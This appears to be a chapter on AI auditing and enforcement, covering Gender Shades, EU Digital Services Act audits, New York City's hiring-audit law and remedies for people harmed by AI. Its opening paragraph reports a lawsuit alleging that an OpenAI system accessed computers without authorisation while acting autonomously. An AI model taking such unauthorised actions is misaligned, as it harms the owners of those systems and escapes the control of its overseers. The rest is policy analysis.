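The clearest step towards enforcement is a private class action filed in San Francisco by a legal advocacy group and a law firm. They allege that OpenAI broke a California law against unauthorised computer access. They also cite California's frontier-model law to argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability on the grounds that its system acted autonomously. Any remedy from the case would require a settlement or a judgment.

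An audit under Illinois's SB 315 might have caught the skipped security checks if OpenAI's framework had promised them and the auditors had come in time. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack if it qualified as a critical safety incident. The plaintiffs would still have needed the computer-access law, because the Illinois Act would have given them no right to sue.

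## From audit findings to enforcement

An auditor who finds that a company skipped its security checks cannot make the company restore them. Someone else has to act. Bad publicity may push the company into a change, a law may oblige it to answer the auditor's recommendations, or a regulator or court may order it to comply. A report that works for one of these routes may be useless for another, as the benefits model shows:

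| Route | Who has to act | What the finding must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The company, under pressure from reporters, customers and rivals | A named product and version, a figure anyone can understand, a test others can repeat | Version 2 of the model wrongly flags 8 per cent of hourly workers and 2 per cent of other claimants |
| Duty to respond | The organisation's managers | A specific recommendation with a date | From 1 March, keep paying claimants until an investigator has checked the flag |
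| Order or fine | A regulator or judge | The rule or promise broken, evidence that survives a challenge, the people affected | The city promised two weeks, but the logs show an average of nine |

Auditors rarely know in advance which route will work, so a good report contains all of this.

The version and date matter because many organisations rent their models, and a provider can change a model while the organisation using it changes nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studies this problem with a test system in which a language model decides whether to invest in a start-up. An audit of the old version may still count after the model changes. New York City, for example, accepts an audit of hiring software for up to a year. If a report gives no version, a company can say it has already replaced the faulty model, and outsiders will struggle to check.

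### The companies Gender Shades named

The best-known case of publicity is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and the researchers needed no special access because any software developer could use them. The test photographs showed members of parliament, nearly half of whom had darker skin. Existing collections of faces were much less balanced. Gizmodo reported that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 per cent of one and 4.4 per cent of another.

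Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they publish it. They sent the companies the paper in December 2017 with the names removed, and published the names the following February. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

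| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months that were much more accurate. Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect control group, so the naming may not explain the whole difference. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, and they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also chose them for particular reasons, Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and felt some pressure, yet its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

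The pattern of improvement doesn't show that the audit caused it either. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but they were already close to zero, so any general upgrade would have helped darker-skinned women more. The strongest evidence of cause is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The audit very probably influenced those two updates, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

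IBM's response also shows why a published finding needs an exact definition of error. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

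Narrow findings tend to produce narrow fixes. The companies improved at guessing gender, which is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on that second task and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM also tried to address the bias by building a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs, but the people in them had not agreed to this use. In 2020, after protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market.

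Famous successes are weak evidence of how often publicity works. Most AI audits are internal, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out, so outsiders may never hear of them or of what followed. Publicity also works better against a company with a brand to protect and customers who can leave than against a city benefits office, because a housing claimant can't take her claim to another city.

### A yearly audit and a duty to answer it

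The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires companies to respond to audit findings. The Act regulates online platforms, with the strictest rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including those from their algorithms, and undergo an independent audit every year. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

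The platform pays for the audit and picks the auditor, the same arrangement that led to false readings in Gujarat. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or declines to reach a conclusion. Google's published response to its second audit explains that a "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a suggested timeframe. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do, but the law sets no deadline for fixing the problem. The platform can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other measures it has taken.

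KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. Almost every service failed overall, but failed only a small share of its obligations. In the most common failure, auditors gave 43 per cent of services a negative opinion on whether they tell people who report illegal content about the decision in time and explain how to contest it.

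The fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 per cent probably reflects some progress. For instance, no service received a negative opinion in 2025 on its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. But KPMG is a DSA auditor and has an interest in showing that the audits work. The percentages also appear to leave out all obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, which include some of the most disputed ones.

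*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X, formerly Twitter, responded to a critical audit. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on X's compliance with parts of its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found, among other things, that X had not properly examined how its recommender systems, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation.

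In KPMG's tally, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second round, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the open investigations. Its audit results had improved after it rejected its first auditor's advice and hired a new auditor.

BDO followed guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The group's argument has some merit, since an auditor should admit when evidence is missing, but an auditor could still report what it found in the evidence it had, as FTI did. The industry's approach gives the least scrutiny to the platforms that most need it, possibly for years while investigations and appeals continue.

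Critics have also questioned the depth of the audits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented their procedures. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not say whether the platform should already have assessed a particular feature. An auditor who treated the benefits office this way would ask for a written policy on delays without measuring any actual delays. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, likewise criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law or judge risks, especially those of recommender systems. He did find some useful material in the reports, including the standards that platforms had set for their own compliance.

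A third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, when some reports were still missing, so a full tally of audit opinions is not yet possible. They found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines give auditors something more specific to test than a general duty to reduce risk.

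Even under a firmer standard, an audit finding doesn't force a platform to change. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running because the site refuses to verify the age of all its visitors. Pornhub answered that verification would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, and FTI rejected that reasoning. The audit procedure worked as designed, producing a clear finding and a response from the platform, but only the Commission can compel Pornhub to act.

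The new reports also show how a company can describe an AI risk without examining its own part in it. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of people without their consent. In its risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make such images cheaper to produce but discussed them mostly as coming from outside X. An auditor who checked only whether the assessment covered the subject could have passed it.

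### Orders, fines and who triggers them

The Commission can go further than any auditor. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, it requests information, opens an investigation, issues a preliminary finding and then makes a final decision, in which it can order the platform to change and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid the fine by making binding commitments first.

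By January 2026, KPMG counted 58 requests for information, which had led to 15 investigations. Only three of these had closed, two with commitments and one with a €120 million fine. X received that fine in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, including its duty to give researchers access to public data. In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. Neither fine was for a harmful AI model. The fines are also weak evidence for the audits, because the Commission bases its decisions on its own findings. The duties on which FTI had faulted X were still under investigation when X was fined.

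In 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI to help decide who could borrow. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discrimination and that one input, the loan default rate at an applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair lending. The allegations were usable partly because they identified a missing test and a specific input, both of which a company can fix and a regulator can check.

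Sanctions aren't always necessary. Kun's model of accountability allows for a direct step from questioning an organisation to changing its system. TikTok, for instance, launched a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for using its app. It hadn't done the required risk assessment, and it later withdrew the scheme from the EU. A company is more likely to give way at this early stage if it believes a fine could follow.

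Regulators often act on problems that others have found. When Birhane and colleagues compared audits by different groups, those by journalists had the most consequences, including product changes, lawsuits and regulatory action. Reporting on Facebook's housing advertisements, for example, contributed to the company's settlement with the US Justice Department. Campaign groups also had considerable effect, often through the courts. The British legal group Foxglove challenged an algorithm that sorted visa applications, and the Home Office stopped using it. The effects of audits by academics and consultancies were often unclear.

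The comparison probably makes journalism look more effective than it is. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies, good and bad, but for journalism they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in the field. A sample of 341 newspaper stories about algorithms would surely include many that changed nothing.

*What Comes After Harm?* supports that suspicion. In the AI incidents it collected, investigations by journalists rarely led to accountability on their own, and cases started by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those started by private parties. The two studies are consistent if journalists are good at finding faults and regulators are good at forcing a response. In that case, an auditor without legal powers should write for regulators as well as journalists.

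Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit has more impact when the auditor names its target, the harm and the change they want. In their view, specific demands matter more than whether the audit takes place before or after launch, or whether the auditor is an insider. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of academic product audits mentioned accountability, while a third mentioned bias.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue decided what the audit would cover, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. The company later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

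### Why good findings go nowhere

Regulators can't use reports they don't know exist, and there is still no general registry of AI audit reports. California's planned registry will list auditors, not their findings. The DSA comes closest because it requires platforms to publish their reports, but the reports are long, legalistic and scattered across company websites. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, therefore built a library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the relevant page. This volunteer tool matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use a different term, and it can misread tables and scanned pages.

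Each entry in an audit registry should give the product and version, the date, the auditor and who paid, the claim tested, the finding, the recommended change and whether anyone has made it. If ten cities bought the same fraud model and the first city's audit found a problem affecting hourly workers, the second city's auditors could look up that result and check for the same problem first. A regulator could search for faults that were still not fixed after a year. Companies would object to a permanent public record of faults they had repaired, so the registry should record the repairs too.

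A lack of deadlines is easier to fix, at least in principle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a strict rule: if a piece of work fails its audit, the AI company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, even during an appeal. The proposal also gives work a separate status once someone has verified its repair, so a promise to fix the fault is not enough. The rule is not yet binding, and it suits products before release better than services already in use, because switching off a whole benefits system would stop everyone's payments. For the fraud model, a better rule would forbid the city from suspending payments based on a flag until an auditor had confirmed the repair, and leave the rest of the system running.

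Enforcement also costs money. Under the DSA, the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their own supervision, so the budget doesn't depend entirely on taxpayers. Even with this funding, cases move slowly, which Albert attributes to the complexity of the rules and to expected retaliation from American companies and the Trump administration. Outside auditors rarely have a dedicated budget. The journalists Birhane and colleagues studied rely on foundations and private donors, who may lose interest long before a regulator finishes its case.

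Outsiders also face legal threats, and companies can publicly attack their methods when they dislike the results. *Gender Shades* reduced both risks by using ordinary developer access, notifying the companies in advance and publishing a method that others could repeat. This approach works only for a product that anyone can use.

Auditors of closed systems need a legal right of access and someone willing to enforce it. The DSA gives approved researchers this right for the largest platforms, and the fine on X shows that a company can be fined for obstructing research. The advice centre that first noticed the stopped housing payments has no such right to test the city's model.

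## New York City's hiring audit law, stage by stage

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their hiring software audited every year and to publish a summary of the results, but it gives outsiders no right to test the software. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and state auditors have since examined most stages of the law's operation and found that some accountability was lost at each.

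### The impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the rule that implements it require an auditor to compare how a tool treats people of different sexes, of different races or ethnicities, and of each combination of the two. For a tool that selects which applicants advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio.

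Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rates are 30 and 22 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is:

$$\frac{33/150}{60/200} = \frac{0.22}{0.30} \approx 0.73$$

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. A ratio of 0.73 would be a warning sign, but with so few applicants it could also be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the eight-point gap runs from about −1 to +17 points.

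The employer must publish the 0.73 but can keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that Local Law 144 requires no particular action in response to an audit. Other laws still forbid discrimination, so an employer could comply with this one while breaking another. The council was relying on publicity to steer job seekers away from employers with bad numbers and push employers to demand fairer software.

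Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, which can hide a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio would be 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, women reach the interview at a third of the men's rate.

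### Deciding whether the law applies

None of this happens unless the employer concludes that its tool falls under the law. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. For example, an employer needs an audit if a test score counts for 40 per cent of a decision and the CV and interview count for 30 per cent each. It no longer needs one if it lowers the score's weight to 30 per cent and raises the other two to 35 per cent each, even if the software stays the same.

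Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law and read the public comments on the draft rule. Campaign groups wanted to delete the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and it stayed. One interviewee said the definition "creates huge loopholes". Some auditors said clients first asked whether complying was worth the money.

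The definition gives employers a reason to rely less on software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and nobody has to audit them.

Local Law 144 places no duties on the companies that build the tools. A vendor may arrange an audit to help its customers, but only the employer or employment agency is responsible for having one. The law is therefore a weak form of assessment before release. It applies when an employer is about to use a product, long after the vendor has made the main design decisions, and it does not require anyone to check for bias by age or disability.

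### Notices and complaints

Candidates who live in the city should hear about a covered tool at least ten business days before the employer uses it on them. A general notice in the careers section of the employer's website is enough, and it need not mention any particular job.

The notice matters for discovering harm because the department has relied mainly on complaints. Its guide asks people to give the tool's name and type and to explain the suspected violation. But an applicant whose employer illegally sent no notice will rarely know the tool's name, or even that a tool was used.

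In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office, which had earlier audited the city's own use of AI, published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office tested the complaints system as part of this work. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit's methods and findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

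The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, reviewed policies and call records, and phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints. Most of the calls never reached the department. N'dure, in a guide for employers, says 75 per cent were misrouted. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

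Genuine complaints were extremely rare, and the department had not tried to find out why. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Because the hotline lost most of the test calls, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

### What goes into an audit

The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the companies choose their own, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that employers' own staff had done early audits, on the theory that another department counted as independent.

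Auditors also struggled to get data, which vendors often hold. Several said vendors refused to hand it over or cited confidentiality agreements. The city's guidance on which records to use was so loose that, one auditor said, someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The department forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said auditors often inferred them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

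The interviews took place in the law's first months, when everyone was still learning, and some auditors declined to take part, but published audits confirm the data problems. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which makes the results look fair to every group but provides no evidence about the tool.

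Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. To see how much this can matter, suppose 50 more people applied for the job in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall from 22 to 16.5 per cent. If it advanced every one, the rate would rise to 41.5 per cent:

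$$\frac{33}{150+50} = 0.165 \qquad\qquad \frac{33+50}{150+50} = 0.415$$

With the men's rate still at 30 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is more believable.

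Impact ratios are unstable for very small groups. The city's rule includes a made-up audit with 23 impact ratios, and only the one for Native American women is below 0.8. Seven of 17 were selected, giving a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because of this instability, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they explain why and still give the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that the smallest minorities, often Indigenous people, get the least protection from the law.

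### What 391 employers posted

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, so the results apply better to professional jobs than to warehouse or restaurant work.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
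|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The study does not conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were ignoring the law, because an audit may be missing from an employer's website for several reasons. The employer may use no hiring software, may have decided that its software is out of scope, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. The students may also have missed a document, or the employer may send notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply.

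Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it has failed to, because only the employer knows whether it uses a covered tool. The term describes what the public can know and does not accuse any particular company. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate either, since the number of employers who should have posted an audit is unknown.

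The researchers wrote to the employers to check their results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. But one employer in the study had published a bias audit and argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, which suggests that even companies and their lawyers found the definition hard to apply.

There are also signs that employers hid bad results. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Employers with poor results therefore have the strongest reason to break the publication rule. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by raising the fine, or by protecting employers who publish a bad figure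 and promptly fix the problem.

The audits that employers did post looked good. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, although auditors had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and the low ones fell at random, about two in five audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. The second study also covered a longer period and included audits posted by vendors.

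It is hard to follow one employer's audits over time. The city has no central collection of them, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. They also found many identical results in several reports from different employers using HireVue's products. This may be legitimate, since the rule allows employers to pool their data, but an applicant to one of those companies can't tell how much of the audit concerns that company.

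### What the city did with the published audits

The department reviewed 32 companies whose audits the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found, and saw almost nothing wrong (one case, according to N'dure). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

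These are potential violations that no tribunal has confirmed, and one company may account for several. But the gap between the two reviews is large, and the 32 companies were an easy group to check. All of them had published an audit, so they were probably among the employers trying hardest to comply. A review of published audits cannot identify employers that publish none. To find them, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that seemed to use or sell hiring software, which the department did not routinely do.

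It is not entirely clear whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could act without one but rarely did. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective".

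The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Limited resources are a fair explanation from a city agency with many other laws to enforce. The claim about non-compliance is much weaker, since null compliance would hide widespread violations from anyone who did not look for them.

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, yearly checks that audits are up to date, and more help from the city's technology office in reviewing them. It would not study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The reforms should help people who already suspect a violation,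 but employers who post nothing face little more risk of enforcement than before.

The department has since become much more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the department more money and staff. Its new research and analytics division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

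However, no fine under Local Law 144 is known, either before Levine or under him. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action in 2025. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found such actions to be rare, with no follow-up to make sure employers fixed the problem, but they mention no penalty. A small fine could have gone unnoticed, since the maximum for a first violation is $500 and few newspapers would report it. But because the law works through publicity, fines that employers never hear about would add little to its effect.

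### What a rejected applicant can obtain

Suppose that one of the 117 women whom the tool turned down in the earlier example lives in Queens and wants to know what happened. Local Law 144 gives her some information but no way to change the result:

| What she might want | What the law gives her |
|---|---|
| Advance notice that software will assess her | Yes, ten business days before use, perhaps only on a website |
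| The qualifications and characteristics it assesses | Yes, with the same notice |
| The type and source of the data, and how long the employer keeps them | Yes, on the website or within 30 days of a written request, unless another law forbids it |
| Assessment by a person instead | Instructions for asking, but no right to it under this law |
| Her own score, or the reason for her rejection | No |
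| A new decision or compensation | No |

She can complain to the department if the employer skipped the audit or the notice. Any penalty would go to the city. If she suspects discrimination, the department will pass her complaint to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a separate law. Local Law 144 does not affect any right she has to sue.

In either case, the published ratio of 0.73 would help her only a little. If the tool had advanced women at the same rate as men, 45 women would have gone forward instead of 33. The audit summary can't show whether she would have been among the additional 12. To find out, she would need the scores and the employer's cut-off, and Local Law 144 does not entitle her to either.

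## Remedy for the people harmed

As far as public records show, most people whom an AI system harms end up like that rejected applicant, with neither a new decision nor any money. The best count comes from *What Comes After Harm?*, whose researchers took 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a database that relies mostly on press reports, and recorded what followed each one. They grouped the responses by goal:

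| Goal | Share of incidents | Actions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), lawsuits (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, bans, prosecutions and dismissals (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removed content and recalls (11%), design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), withdrawal of a product or feature (4%) |

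The 15 per cent figure overstates how many people received something, because it counts penalties as well as payments. Compensation, recorded in 65 incidents, is the better figure, but it leaves out people who had a wrong decision corrected, since the taxonomy has no category for that.

The researchers developed the categories by reading 200 incidents closely, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo apply them to the whole set. They checked the model against human coders on a sample with 20 incidents for each type of action. It was right 87 per cent of the time about actions and 79 per cent about who took them. That is accurate enough for common responses such as public statements, but less so for rare ones such as compensation. If the model had misjudged compensation in 13 per cent of all incidents, it would have made 138 mistakes, twice the number of payments it found. The real error is probably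 smaller, because most reports plainly mention no payment, but the 6 per cent figure for compensation is still rough.

Relying on the press is a larger problem, because newspapers report the accident but may miss a settlement that comes three years later and forbids both sides to discuss it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a larger count, has the same weakness. It used 9,705 entries from three databases and found financial or market responses in 12.6 to 15.8 per cent of those it could classify, depending on the database. That category also includes some fines and bans on sales, and the percentages leave out 2,803 entries with no reported response. The study used only one article per entry, usually the first, so it would have missed most later payments. Both studies probably undercount compensation, and neither can show by how much.

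### Corrections, money, apologies and deletion

To correct a decision, someone with authority has to look at the facts again without relying on the model's output, replace the decision and undo its effects. For a benefit claimant wrongly flagged for fraud, that means paying what she is owed, removing the fraud marker from her file and telling anyone else who received it. The last step is easy to forget, and if it is missed, a landlord or another benefits office may go on treating her as a suspect. The correction can start with her appeal, or the agency can reopen every similar case itself. In hiring, a correction often comes too late because someone else already has the job.

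Compensation is then the obvious substitute. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so he could prove what the chatbot had told him.

Larger payments often involve a public authority, which can obtain money for people who might never have sued. *What Comes After Harm?* includes two examples. The District of Columbia's attorney general brought a case against the delivery company DoorDash over its use of drivers' tips, and DoorDash paid $2.5 million, of which about $1.5 million went to drivers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered two background-check companies to pay $10.5 million over inaccurate reports. The paper incorrectly describes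 the DoorDash payment as the settlement of a class action and the background-check payment as one made without a public legal mandate.

Apologies cost little, and public statements are by far the most common response, but many of these statements deny fault. For example, after a crash involving its driver-assistance system, Tesla published vehicle logs that pointed to driver error. The editors of the AI Incident Database use a stricter definition, counting a response only if the organisation directly acknowledges the incident. *From Incidents to Insights* found such responses for just 48 incidents. An apology is worth most to someone falsely accused, provided that it names her, states what went wrong and withdraws the accusation. Company lawyers often resist apologising because a court might treat the apology as an admission of fault, although several Canadian provinces have laws that prevent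 this.

The fourth form is an order to delete data or the models built from them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the pictures of users who had closed their accounts, along with facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a person's photo gives her back some control over it, while deleting the model mainly stops the company from profiting from its use of the photos and protects people it might have scanned later. Such an order also depends on the company knowing which data went into which model. If it kept no datasheet, it may be unable to tell which models it must delete.

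### Who has to prove what

A benefit claimant who wants the city to repay a late-rent fee has to show that the flag was wrong, that it stopped her payment, and that the missing payment caused the fee. Her bank statement can prove the third point, but she needs the city's logs to prove the first two. If the city deleted the logs after six months, she may be unable to prove a valid claim.

The burden differs between laws:

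| Claim | What the person must prove | What the organisation must prove or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading information, as in the Air Canada case | The company carelessly misled her, she relied on it and she lost money | Nothing at first |
| Compensation under EU data protection law | A breach, damage and a link between them | To escape liability, that it was in no way responsible |
| EU product liability, under the new directive | A defect, a covered type of damage and a link, though courts can presume some of this | Evidence that a court orders it to disclose |
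| US employment discrimination, without proof of intent | A specific practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage | The practice is necessary for the job or, in age cases, rests on a reasonable factor other than age |

Discrimination is the hardest claim for someone to prove alone. A rejected applicant knows her own result, but showing a pattern requires the results of thousands of other applicants, along with their age, race or sex. The employer or vendor holds the results, and perhaps nobody recorded the personal details.

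The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to ease this burden. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but does not have to show that the developer was careless. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer may try to rebut either presumption.

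These rules would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program but would do little for the people in the benefits case. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, nor discrimination or a breach of privacy in itself. A claimant who became clinically depressed after losing her payments might have a case against the developer, but one who only paid late fees would not.

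A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these people. The European Commission put it forward in 2022, and it dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for financial loss and discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, if a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

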